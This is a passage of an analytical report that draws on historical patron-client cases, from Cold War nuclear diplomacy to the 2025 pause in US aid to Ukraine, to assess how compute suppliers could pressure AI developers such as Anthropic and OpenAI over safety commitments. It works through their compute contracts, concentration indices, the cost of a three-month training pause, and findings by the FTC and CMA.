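|---|---|---|
| Opposes the commitment | Weakens it | Palau's nuclear ban |
| Supports it, with no stronger competing aim | Strengthens it | South Korea from December 1975 |
| Supports it, but wants something else more | Little effect, or weakens it once the client sees that it can ignore the patron | Pakistan from 1981 to 1989 |
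| Does not care | Little effect | Most routine votes at the United Nations |

It is easy to mistake a patron's public statements for its actual position. American laws were stricter in 1985 than when Washington dealt with South Korea, so someone who relied on those laws and on American speeches would have expected it to treat Pakistan at least as strictly. Washington was more lenient because the White House had a more urgent use for Pakistan.

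A patron's silence can also mislead observers. The campaign against Park's plant was largely secret, and South Korean newspapers reported Schlesinger's visit as a routine security meeting. Lanoszka says Washington kept its pressure on South Korea and Taiwan quiet to avoid alarming China and Japan. An observer in Seoul or Taipei could easily have mistaken this silence for indifference. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of American nonproliferation policy, finds more generally that governments sometimes choose not to publicise violations they know about.

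A patron may also be undecided. In July 1975 Kissinger had not yet decided whether to oppose the French plant. One State Department bureau was willing to accept it under extra controls, and Sneider wanted to ask Park for a delay while hinting that Washington understood his interest in an eventual bomb. Congress was less flexible and already likely to refuse the reactor credits. A client that heard from only one of them could have badly misjudged what it would have to give up.

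What a patron is prepared to lose is a better guide to what it wants. Habib and Lord recommended refusing credits to Seoul even though they knew this might push it towards French reactors and lose American companies orders. With Pakistan, Washington would not risk its supply route into Afghanistan. Comparable evidence about a compute supplier would be a sale or product launch it gave up to uphold a developer's safety rule.

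Any finding about what a patron wants needs a date, because what it wants can change. The United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme for about nine years and stopped within two years of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, although its declared policy on nuclear weapons had hardly changed.

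## Judging whether a threat to cut supplies would work

Pakistan kept its American aid through most of the 1980s because Washington needed a route into Afghanistan. Robert Keohane had described similar bargains in his 1971 article "The Big Influence of Small Allies". The United States armed and protected dozens of weaker governments, yet often adjusted its own policy to suit them. Part of Keohane's explanation was that if the State Department was unsympathetic, an ally's diplomats could go to the Pentagon, which wanted to keep its bases, or to friendly voters and companies.

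James's *Influencing the United States* updated Keohane's account fifty years later. It sorts the allies' methods into bargaining, lobbying (sometimes through a diaspora) and building political and institutional bonds, but we can't tell from this list how often the methods work.

### Requests to allies at war

The political scientist Barbara Elias counted demands and refusals for *Why Allies Rebel*, a book about foreign powers that sent troops to help local governments fight insurgents. The local governments were about as dependent as a client can be, and some would probably have fallen without the foreign troops.

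Elias (2020) explains in *Methodology* that the data came from thousands of American, Indian and Soviet government documents about the everyday running of five alliances. Elias identified 460 specific requests, such as American calls for Kabul to act against corruption, and recorded whether the local government complied with each. Four chapters, *The USA in Iraq*, *The USA in Afghanistan* (2020), *The USA in Vietnam* and *The USSR in Afghanistan*, cover 380 of the requests. The other 80 were India's requests to Sri Lanka.

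| War | Years | Requests | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Iraq | 2004–2010 | 106 | Washington had to negotiate with two governments, in Baghdad and Erbil |
| United States in Afghanistan | 2001–2011 | 148 | Kabul often left work to the Americans even when it agreed with them |
| United States in Vietnam | 1964–1973 | 105 | Compliance rose sharply after the enemy's Tet Offensive of 1968 |
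| India in Sri Lanka | 1987–1990 | 80 | The government was strong enough to fight insurgents and resist Indian advice |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan | 1978–1980 | 21 | Moscow stopped asking and took over the Afghan state |

Even when a patron had an army in the country, the local government complied fully with only about a third of its requests, partly with another third and not at all with the rest. Elias (2020) reports in *Conclusion* that these proportions were consistent across the wars.

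That figure is not the chance that any particular demand would succeed. It counts minor and major requests equally, and it omits both requests that patrons never made because they expected a refusal and policies that clients changed before anyone asked. The documents came from the patrons' side, and officials may have been more likely to record a refusal than a favour.

### When the patron can do without the client

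Elias (2020), in *Why Local Allies Defy or Comply with Requests from Intervening Allies*, explains the pattern with four variables. Two are fairly simple: a government is less likely to comply if it lacks the capacity to do what the patron wants, and more likely to comply if the enemy poses an acute threat, as the Tet Offensive did to Saigon.

The other two factors are whether the patron and client want the same policy and whether the patron needs the client to carry it out. Each changes the effect of the other.

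| Do they want the same policy? | Can the patron carry it out alone? | What the client tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Leaves the work to the patron |
| Yes | No | Complies |
| No | Yes | Takes part, so that the patron doesn't go ahead without it |
| No | No | Refuses |

When a patron and its client disagree over a policy, the patron has leverage mainly if it could carry out the policy without the client. According to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), this is the only situation in which the patron's leverage is significant. The client can't stop the policy by refusing, but it can gain some say over how the patron carries it out by joining in. If the policy requires the local parliament to pass a law, however, the patron can't do that itself, no matter how much money it supplies.

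The evidence is weaker for the table's first row, where the client leaves work to a patron it agrees with. *The USA in Afghanistan* describes free-riding in Afghanistan as unusual and not observed in the book's other wars. *The Critical Ally*, an earlier version of the study, included a fifth variable, wartime complications, that the book dropped. The four-part scheme is therefore a useful guide to where leverage lies, but it may not hold in every case.

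Whether a supplier's threat would work on an AI developer depends partly on what the supplier could do without the developer. Suppose a cloud company wants to sell a new model before the developer has finished testing it. If the cloud company already has a copy and the right to sell it, the developer might accept a shorter test to keep some control over the release. If the cloud company has no such right, it needs the developer's agreement and can only threaten to withhold compute.

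A threat to cut supplies is harder to believe when the patron can't easily replace the client. Elias argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Local Partners Are Not Proxies* that patrons also depend on their clients for local knowledge and legitimacy, which money can't readily replace. *Going to War with the Allies You Have* similarly argues that governments that fought groups linked to al-Qaeda expected America's interest in that fight to outlast any anger over their brutality or failure to reform.

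### Aid with conditions in El Salvador

Walter Ladwig's research on El Salvador suggests that patrons often have more leverage than they use. During the country's twelve-year civil war, the United States sent the government money, weapons and 55 military advisers, but did not fight the left-wing rebels directly. In *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, Ladwig concludes from the war that influence comes more from tight conditions on aid than from generosity.

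Ladwig compares two ways of using aid. Under inducement, the patron gives freely and hopes that a confident, grateful client will take its advice. Under conditionality, the client gets aid only if it does something specific. El Salvador is a good test case because Washington kept switching between the two, as Ladwig explains in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016).

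Jimmy Carter's administration attached conditions to its aid to El Salvador, with some success. Ronald Reagan's administration preferred to reassure the Salvadoran government, but by 1983 it had accepted that reassurance wasn't working. At the end of that year, Vice President George H. W. Bush went to San Salvador in secret and listed the reforms required for aid to continue. Political reforms followed, and in 1984 voters elected José Napoleón Duarte president. The Reagan administration then largely dropped its conditions, reform stalled, and political violence increased again. As president, Bush restored conditions to push the government to enter peace talks and prosecute the murderers of six Jesuit priests.

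Ladwig identified sixteen attempts at influence during the war and found that conditions consistently worked better than inducements. A later book added the Philippines and South Vietnam. According to NDU Press (2018), the clients covered in the book almost always complied when Washington attached conditions and never did when it offered only inducements.

Those results are probably less clear-cut than they look. Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, points out that only three of the sixteen attempts used inducement, and that the two methods often overlapped. Late in the war, Washington put conditions on military aid while economic aid kept flowing. Congress and the Reagan White House also sent different messages, and American officials disagreed about whether the Salvadorans had complied. Even a willing Salvadoran president could not always control the army. Ucko still expects that a larger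 sample would favour conditions.

A patron's conditions can also force a client to adopt a bad policy. Under American pressure in 1984, El Salvador adopted austerity measures that thousands of people protested in the streets, and its economy grew by only 1 percent between 1984 and 1989. Elias found that compliance had little effect on who won a war, partly because the patrons' advice was not always good. A developer's decision to accept or refuse its supplier's demand does not by itself show whether the public is safer.

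Other researchers are less impressed by how much El Salvador changed. The Belfer Center's *Take the Money and Run* emphasises stubborn elites and limited reforms. *Small footprint, small payoff*, a study of American training and equipment for foreign armies, found that such aid has modest military benefits at best, and only if the donor is intrusive and sets conditions, which is rare.

Ladwig and Elias studied different levels of American commitment, which explains why they seem to disagree about what money can achieve. The United States could threaten to leave El Salvador because it could accept the consequences of leaving. In Vietnam and Iraq, its own soldiers and reputation were at stake, so local leaders had less reason to believe it would leave. Ladwig also warns that public praise weakens later threats. If an American president says on television that a government's survival is vital,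 that government is unlikely to believe a warning that its aid will stop.

Several of the conditions the United States set for El Salvador required restraint, such as action against the leaders of death squads. A supplier that wanted a developer to test its models properly could likewise set a measurable requirement and a deadline, and provide compute only after the developer had met the requirement. If the supplier expressed general support for safety but provided compute unconditionally, its approach would be closer to Reagan's first policy.

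### Soviet oil and Cuba

Much of El Salvador's aid continued while Washington bargained over conditions. A patron that actually interrupts supply puts its leverage to a harsher test.

In 1967 Cuba got nearly all its oil from the Soviet Union, and the American embargo left it few alternatives. Fidel Castro was backing guerrillas in Latin America and attacking the region's pro-Soviet communist parties as timid. Moscow wanted better relations with governments the guerrillas were trying to overthrow. Premier Alexei Kosygin visited Havana that June, but the two sides remained far apart.

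Soviet oil deliveries then failed to keep up with Cuba's growing needs. On 2 January 1968 Castro announced petrol rationing and told Cubans that the Soviet Union had limited ability to supply more. He did not become more obedient at first. Later that month his government put a pro-Soviet faction of the Cuban Communist Party on trial, and Cuba stayed away from an international meeting of communist parties in Budapest. But in August Castro defended the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia, while admitting that it violated Czechoslovak sovereignty. Relations with Moscow improved, and over the next few years Cuba reduced its support for guerrillas in Latin America.

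The evidence linking Soviet oil to Castro's position on Czechoslovakia is circumstantial. Moscow limited the growth of oil supplies but did not stop deliveries, and no public Soviet demand tied oil to his position. Castro also had other reasons for taking it. He disliked the liberal reforms in Prague and wanted to know that the Soviet bloc would defend a threatened socialist government like his. The guerrilla strategy in Latin America had also suffered a severe setback when Bolivian soldiers killed Che Guevara in October 1967.

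The timing and motive fit the standard of proof set out earlier, but there is little direct evidence linking Soviet pressure to Castro's decision, and there is no good comparison case. The pressure probably made reconciliation more attractive, but the evidence is too weak to say that it caused his change of line. Cuba also kept refusing to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Moscow had helped to write and which opened for signature in 1968, and joined only in 2002.

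### Abkhazia and other unrecognised clients

A territory that few governments recognise should be easier to coerce than Cuba was, because there are fewer other governments it can turn to for support. Caspersen and Gueudet expected this too. Their account of Republika Srpska, the Serb territory that broke away from Bosnia in 1992, shows how a patron can bypass a client that still refuses to comply.

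From May 1993, Serbia tried to coerce Republika Srpska's leaders into accepting a series of peace plans that would have freed Serbia from international sanctions. They held out for two years. In August 1995, an agreement brokered through the Serbian Orthodox Church made Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, the lead negotiator for both Serbia and Republika Srpska. At the peace talks in Dayton, Ohio, he negotiated behind closed doors and, without the approval of Republika Srpska's delegates, accepted a settlement that returned the territory to Bosnia. As Elias would predict, Serbia got its way once it no longer needed its client's consent.

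A second patron is useful to a client state only if it will keep supplying what the first one did. Republika Srpska found no new patron. Its foreign ministry tried to expand its offices abroad, but was so short of money that it asked local companies for donations. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated territory inside Azerbaijan, turned to Russia after Armenia failed to protect it in the 2020 war. Russian peacekeepers took over its defence, and its leaders courted Moscow, partly by making Russian an official language, but Azerbaijan conquered the territory in 2023.

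Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in the 1990s, relies on Russia for its defence and much of its budget. On 1 September 2024 Russia suspended payments that topped up the salaries of teachers, doctors and other public employees. It complained that Abkhazia had not kept promises, including measures to open its economy to Russian investors. It also wanted to charge commercial prices for electricity it had supplied cheaply.

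At first the government gave way, and on 30 October it signed an agreement offering Russian investors tax breaks and property rights. Many Abkhaz feared that these investors would buy up their small territory, and on 15 November, when parliament was due to vote on the agreement, protesters stormed the government complex. President Aslan Bzhania resigned four days later, and parliament rejected the agreement on 3 December.

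The electricity shortage then became severe. It was only partly a sanction, because water was low at the dam on the border with Georgia that supplies most of Abkhazia's power. But in earlier winters cheap Russian electricity had made up the shortfall. In December homes had power for only a few hours a day, until Russia began emergency deliveries on the 23rd. Russia resumed the salary payments early in 2025, although parliament had not reversed its vote. On 1 March Badra Gunba, Bzhania's former vice-president and Moscow's preferred candidate, won the presidential election.

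The cut-off got the agreement signed but not ratified, and it helped bring down the president who had signed it. Longer hardship could have put a friendly successor at risk, and Russia may have decided that having one mattered more than the agreement. Russia's earlier conduct had also caused some resentment. Caspersen and Gueudet note that Abkhazia and South Ossetia, another territory that broke away from Georgia, both complained that Russia gave them less economic support than it had promised when it recognised them in 2008.

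### The American pause in aid to Ukraine

On 28 February 2025 President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance quarrelled with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in front of reporters at the White House. On 3 March the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, and within two days it had also stopped sharing intelligence. American officials said they wanted Ukraine to show that it was committed to peace negotiations with Russia.

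Zelensky called the White House meeting regrettable on 4 March and proposed a truce in the air and at sea. Ukraine had previously insisted that security guarantees come first, but at talks in Jeddah a week later it accepted an American proposal for a full 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same. The United States lifted both pauses that day. Russia did not accept the ceasefire.

The pause probably sped up Ukraine's concession, given the timing, though Zelensky also needed to repair relations after the quarrel. Ukraine did not agree that month to recognise Russia's annexations or to hand over territory it still held. Trump had also wanted a separate agreement on Ukraine's minerals to treat past American aid as a debt, but the agreement signed on 30 April did not.

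Whether Ukraine was an American client is disputed. It relied on the United States for weapons and intelligence that it could not quickly replace, which makes it a client if the term is defined by supply. But it was defending itself against an invasion, made many of its own weapons and had received more total aid from European governments than from Washington. The label can also suggest that Washington directed the war. That same week the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the war a proxy war between nuclear powers, and the Kremlin agreed. Elias objects to the word "proxy" because it implies that a sponsor can steer its partner simply by supplying or removing resources. "Client" fairly describes Ukraine's dependence in March 2025 only if it does not imply the same.

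### When cut-offs worked

| Client | Patron's demand | Interruption | Conceded | Still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Never public; probably less support for guerrillas | Oil shortfall from late 1967 into 1968 | Defended the invasion of Czechoslovakia; later reduced support for guerrillas | Signing the nuclear treaty |
| Abkhazia | Access for Russian investors, among other measures | Salary payments stopped for about five months | Signed an investment agreement | Ratifying it |
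| Ukraine | Commitment to peace negotiations | About a week | Accepted a ceasefire without prior guarantees | Recognising Russia's annexations |

The patrons were most successful when one leader could deliver the concession alone. Zelensky could accept a ceasefire and Castro could give a speech, but Bzhania needed parliament to approve what he signed. Palau's high voting threshold had frustrated Washington in much the same way. Likewise, a developer's safety promise is more vulnerable to a supplier's threat if the chief executive can change it alone than if an independent board has to agree.

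Threats also worked better when the patron could go ahead without the client. American and Russian officials had already met in Riyadh in February 2025 without Ukraine, so Kyiv had reason to fear that they would negotiate a settlement without it. Russia, by contrast, could not pass a law for Abkhazia. Cuba fits less well, since Moscow could not run Castro's foreign policy for him and he still moved towards the Soviet position. That is another reason to suspect that oil only partly explains his shift.

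Washington also benefited from how quickly the cut-off took effect. An army can store shells for a while, but intelligence about an approaching missile is useless unless it arrives in time. Lost salary supplements hurt Abkhaz families more gradually, which gave opponents of the investment agreement time to organise. A developer that serves its customers from rented chips would feel a cut-off almost as quickly as Ukraine did.

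Ukraine also knew what it had to do to get its supplies back, and they resumed as soon as it did so. South Korea faced a similarly specific choice over its reprocessing plant in 1975. A client gains much less by giving in if it expects the patron to return with a larger demand.

None of these patrons got everything it wanted, but the record of actual cut-offs probably makes threats look weaker than they are, because it leaves out the clients that yielded to the threat alone. The same is true of the nuclear sanctions that Miller studied.

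## Measuring an AI developer's dependence on its compute suppliers

Losing American intelligence hurt Ukraine within days, whereas Cuba could ration petrol and carry on for months. An assessor has to look at an AI developer's contracts to find out how quickly losing a compute supplier would hurt it.

The assessor first lists the developer's suppliers, the amount it has promised each one, the dates, and the circumstances in which either side may leave. The assessor then looks for alternatives, which count only if someone has spare capacity, the developer can afford it, and the developer's software runs on the chips. Switching time matters as much as price. These facts give a rough idea of L in the earlier inequality, which is what the developer would lose in a cut-off. The suppliers' own reliance on the developer gives a rough idea of C, their cost of carrying out a threat.

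Anthropic is the better example to work through because it has published far more about its contracts than OpenAI, which is still privately owned. Anthropic released the prospectus for its stock market listing (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026 and filed three amendments in November.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimums that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the SpaceX contracts. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figure for Broadcom, a chip company that helps turn Google's designs into hardware.

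| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | The same, but Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that never arrive |
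| Broadcom | $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Rent for computing equipment |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The three cloud contracts are take-or-pay obligations.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely. Reuters, working from a confidential draft of the prospectus, reported at least $518 billion over about a decade, with about 80 percent of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic had signed new contracts in the meantime, but the totals also count different things, since the larger one includes leases that had not yet begun. The individual contracts are therefore a better basis for measurement than any headline figure.

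### How concentrated the supply is

A simple measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each supplier's share of the developer's compute. A developer with one supplier scores 1, and a developer with five equal suppliers scores 0.2. Hirschman used an early version of this measure in his 1945 book to show how far a country's trade depended on a few partners.

The five amounts in the table add up to $557.9 billion. Google's share is 21.7 percent, Amazon's 19.7, Microsoft's 8.0, Broadcom's 28.9 and SpaceX's 21.6, so the index is

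0.217² + 0.197² + 0.080² + 0.289² + 0.216² ≈ 0.22

This is about as concentrated as having four or five equal suppliers. But if the Broadcom leases are for Google-designed chips, it makes sense to count them with Google. Google's share then rises to 51 percent and the index rises to 0.35, equivalent to about three equal suppliers. The older Reuters figures, which also include over $20 billion for the chip designer AMD, give the same two results.

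The evidence that the leased chips are Google's is good but indirect. In an announcement carried by the Singaporean investment fund GIC, Anthropic described an agreement "with Google and Broadcom" for five gigawatts of capacity on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* also describes a planned $36 billion deal in which investors would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing part of the chips' later value.

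The right index depends on the threat. Google could affect the supply of future TPUs whoever leases them out, so 0.35 is the better figure for Anthropic's next generation of hardware. Google would find it harder to switch off TPUs that Anthropic already leases in another company's building, so 0.22 is the better figure for those machines. The prospectus includes an estimate of another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. Adding the midpoint to Google's total would raise the index to about 0.42.

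The index also leaves out timing. Anthropic expects to spend about $3.1 billion a month with SpaceX once all the capacity arrives, which was expected in December 2026. That is more than its average monthly minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. So for the next few months, Anthropic may rely most on SpaceX, the supplier that can leave soonest.

A lower index doesn't always mean more freedom. If Anthropic signed a large take-or-pay contract with a sixth company, the index would fall, but Anthropic would have another bill to pay during a pause.

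### Finding a replacement

Anthropic has already done a lot of the software work needed to switch between makes of chip. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors, and uses its own software to assign jobs among them. The company says this software took "years of significant investment to build" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

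The software is useful only if there are free chips to move to. Anthropic usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The company has also described a long-running shortage, with customers wanting more than it could supply. A replacement on ordinary terms would therefore probably take more than a year.

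Developers can get compute faster by renting it at short notice, but it costs more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its total compute bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended prospectus as saying that this "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under longer contracts. This spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third.

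Those rentals show that Anthropic can find billions of dollars' worth of capacity quickly, but not that it could do so again after a dispute with Google or Amazon. Some of the short-term capacity may well be SpaceX's, and machines Anthropic is already using can't also replace capacity it loses.

Anthropic is also less exposed to losing a supplier because most of its computing doesn't serve customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. If one supplier stopped, Anthropic could shift research capacity to serving customers and delay its next model. It would be worse off than its rivals within months, but its customers might notice little, which makes its position look more like Cuba's than Ukraine's.

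The cushion doesn't help with lost sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Rijo notes that Anthropic pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales. A cloud company in a dispute with Anthropic could stop promoting its models as well as renting it chips, so an estimate of L that covers only compute is too low.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this exposure by leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that partners run for it. Its first such data centre began operating in 2026. The arrangement gives the cloud companies less day-to-day control, but the leases commit Anthropic to more fixed payments.

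### What a three-month pause would cost

Suppose Anthropic stopped training new models for three months because its safety tests had gone badly. The cloud minimums give a first estimate of how much it would pay for machines it wasn't using. The calculation spreads each minimum evenly over its contract:

| Supplier | Minimum | Months | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | 88 | $1.4bn |
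| Amazon | $110.0bn | 120 | $0.9bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | 80 | $0.6bn |
| Total | $276.2bn | | $2.9bn |

Three months would come to about $8.6 billion, which Anthropic would owe with or without a pause. This is the most it could pay these three companies in an average quarter without getting anything in return.

The actual waste would be smaller, because Anthropic would keep serving its customers. If customers used a third of the capacity, about $5.7 billion worth would sit idle. Some of that could go to safety research, or to customers Anthropic had been turning away. Anthropic could also let its most expensive short-term rentals lapse and move that work onto machines it has to pay for anyway. Since those rentals cost $5.0 billion in one quarter, a short pause might waste very little compute. Payments are likely to start low and rise as the suppliers deliver more capacity, so spreading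 them evenly probably overstates what Anthropic would pay in the early years.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the leases. The Broadcom leases would average $2.7 billion a month once they were all running, which would add $8.1 billion over three months. The estimate also leaves out SpaceX and power contracts, which can last 20 years and don't cap the fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. A cruder three-month figure that includes everything is $17.7 billion, a quarter of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the 12 months after September 2026.

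These figures exclude the sales Anthropic would lose by releasing its next model late, which could easily be the largest cost. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a pause delayed a similar increase by three months, the lost sales would cost Anthropic about as much as the idle machines.

Anthropic could afford this once, since it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares in its listing at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion before fees, although existing shareholders had planned to sell a small part of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its compute purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. If Anthropic has in fact left itself that much room,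 it should be able to survive a bad quarter.

Anthropic's compute contracts make a short pause expensive but possible, while a pause of a year or more would be much harder to keep to. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute bills stay fixed. If rivals released better models during a long pause, Anthropic could lose the revenue that pays those bills.

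### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI's figures come from its suppliers' filings and from company announcements. The market newsletter AIStockWire adds them up to $730.4 billion in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300bn | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250bn | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | About $138bn | Not disclosed |
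| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4bn together | Partly |

The Amazon figure is Amazon's $248 billion from the two developers minus Anthropic's $110 billion. The tally also leaves out the chip deals OpenAI announced with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025.

The concentration index for these contracts is about 0.32, close to Anthropic's higher figure. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, which would have put OpenAI's index close to 1. If dependence on one supplier erodes safety commitments, the pressure from Microsoft should have been stronger before that date than after it.

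The same pause calculation isn't possible for OpenAI, because the payment dates and exit terms for most of the money it has committed are not public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Oracle contract would run for about five years. On that basis, payments to Oracle alone would average about $5 billion a month, more than Anthropic's three cloud minimums combined. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of that OpenAI would owe if it left the machines idle.

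### What the suppliers would lose

Some suppliers could bear the loss of a developer much more easily than others. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier with that supplier's revenue. The commitment equaled 63 percent of revenue for SpaceX and 39 percent for Broadcom, but 4.1 percent for Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon.

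A supplier's backlog, the orders customers have signed but it has not yet delivered, indicates its future sales. AI developers make up a much larger share of the backlog than of current sales.

| Supplier | Developer | Share of backlog | Date of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI | About 57% | November 2025 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 45% | December 2025 |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | About 40% | September 2025 |
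| Amazon's cloud | Anthropic | About 19% | September 2026 |

Microsoft published its own percentage. The Oracle and CoreWeave figures are rougher estimates, made by dividing OpenAI's announced contracts by the backlog each company reported. All three are about a year old, and new orders will have changed them. Google Cloud's share is uncertain because Alphabet refers to Anthropic in its filings only as "a private company", and estimates of the contract's value have ranged from about $115 billion to $200 billion.

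Going by these numbers, Oracle would have great trouble replacing OpenAI as a customer, so a threat by Oracle to cut OpenAI off would not be very believable. SpaceX is in a similar position with Anthropic. Google and Microsoft could lose Anthropic as a compute customer without much harm to their total revenue, so the same threat from either of them would be more believable.

Anthropic's dependence on Amazon is harder to measure because Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic had promised to spend with it. Cutting off compute could damage Anthropic and cost Amazon far more as an investor than as a supplier. Amazon therefore has a reason not to carry out a threat to do so, and a strong interest in how fast Anthropic grows.

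Under take-or-pay terms, a supplier gets a minimum payment whether or not the machines are running, so as a seller it has little reason to object to a three-month pause. A supplier that charges by use would lose money from the first day. Take-or-pay terms therefore make a pause expensive for Anthropic, but they also make Google, Amazon and Microsoft less likely to threaten it over one. These companies still have reasons to object as shareholders in Anthropic and sellers of its models, but as its rivals they might be happy to see it slow down.

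### What regulators found

Two regulators have examined whether these partnerships give the suppliers influence as well as income. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the agency's legal powers to obtain documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

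The agreements gave the cloud companies consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees". In some cases a cloud company could potentially influence the developer through a board seat or a right to be consulted. The developers also had to spend a large part of the money they received from a cloud partner on that partner's services, which FTC staff called circular spending. An investment can therefore increase a developer's dependence even though it looks like extra cash.

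Exclusivity terms and technical barriers could make it harder for a developer to change providers or use several at once. The cloud companies also received confidential information about the developers' models, finances and customers, and some agreements may have let the two sides place engineers in each other's companies. These arrangements resemble the monitoring that Sylvan and Majeski require of a patron, with engineers in the role of military attachés.

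The staff combined or anonymised much of the evidence, so readers often can't tell which company held which right. The companies' submissions also ended in September 2024, before most of the contracts described above. The study is good evidence that such terms exist, but not that Google or Amazon holds a particular right today. The staff did not examine safety commitments or decide whether anyone had broken the law.

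The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy, the lowest of three levels of control in British law. The CMA looks at voting rights, board seats, and other sources of influence such as commercial agreements and financial dependence. A company can have material influence without owning a majority of the shares, and without ever using that influence.

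The CMA reached a different result for each partnership:

- In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its powers, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft for compute was part of the reason.

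The Microsoft decision is the most useful of the three because a regulator with access to internal documents treated compute supply as a source of influence over policy. But the CMA was examining commercial policy and competition. Its finding means that Microsoft could have influenced OpenAI's decisions, but a claim that safety commitments eroded would still need evidence that Microsoft influenced a decision about safety. The Google decision is also dated, because Anthropic has since promised Google far more money.

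### Contract terms that affect a safety commitment

Minimum payments that a developer can escape only in narrow circumstances are the clearest risk to a promise to pause. None of the exits in Anthropic's three cloud contracts covers a safety problem with its own models. A contract could protect the promise by letting the developer postpone some of its minimum payments, or rent the idle machines to somebody else, if its published tests went badly. The supplier would probably charge for that option, and the price the developer was willing to pay would give some idea of how much it valued its promise.

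The conditions on Anthropic's future funding may matter more than its compute bills. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, but it can defer the funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon is to provide a further $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic says it has beaten the revenue targets in the past, and it may not need the money after its listing. But both arrangements tie funding to growth, so a long pause could delay the money even if nobody at Google or Amazon objected to the pause. An exception for safety delays would remove that penalty.

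Broadcom's terms are more mixed. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of its rent in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. That would cover about five quarters of rent at the average rate, which could help Anthropic through a pause. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic would owe more at the end of a pause paid for this way.

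The suppliers' shares in Anthropic mostly carry no vote, and its agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent. These terms protect Anthropic's safety policy from a shareholder vote, though each supplier can waive its own cap. Microsoft, by contrast, has held a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions.

A developer's promise to withhold a model is much safer if the contract requires the supplier to get the developer's approval for each release and lets the developer withdraw a model after a failed test.

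A short notice period makes it easier for a developer to pause, but it also exposes the developer to a quick cut-off. The SpaceX contracts will let Anthropic stop paying within months, and will let SpaceX stop supplying compute just as quickly. A safer contract would let the developer leave on short notice, require long notice from the supplier, and bar the supplier from cutting capacity because the developer had delayed a release.

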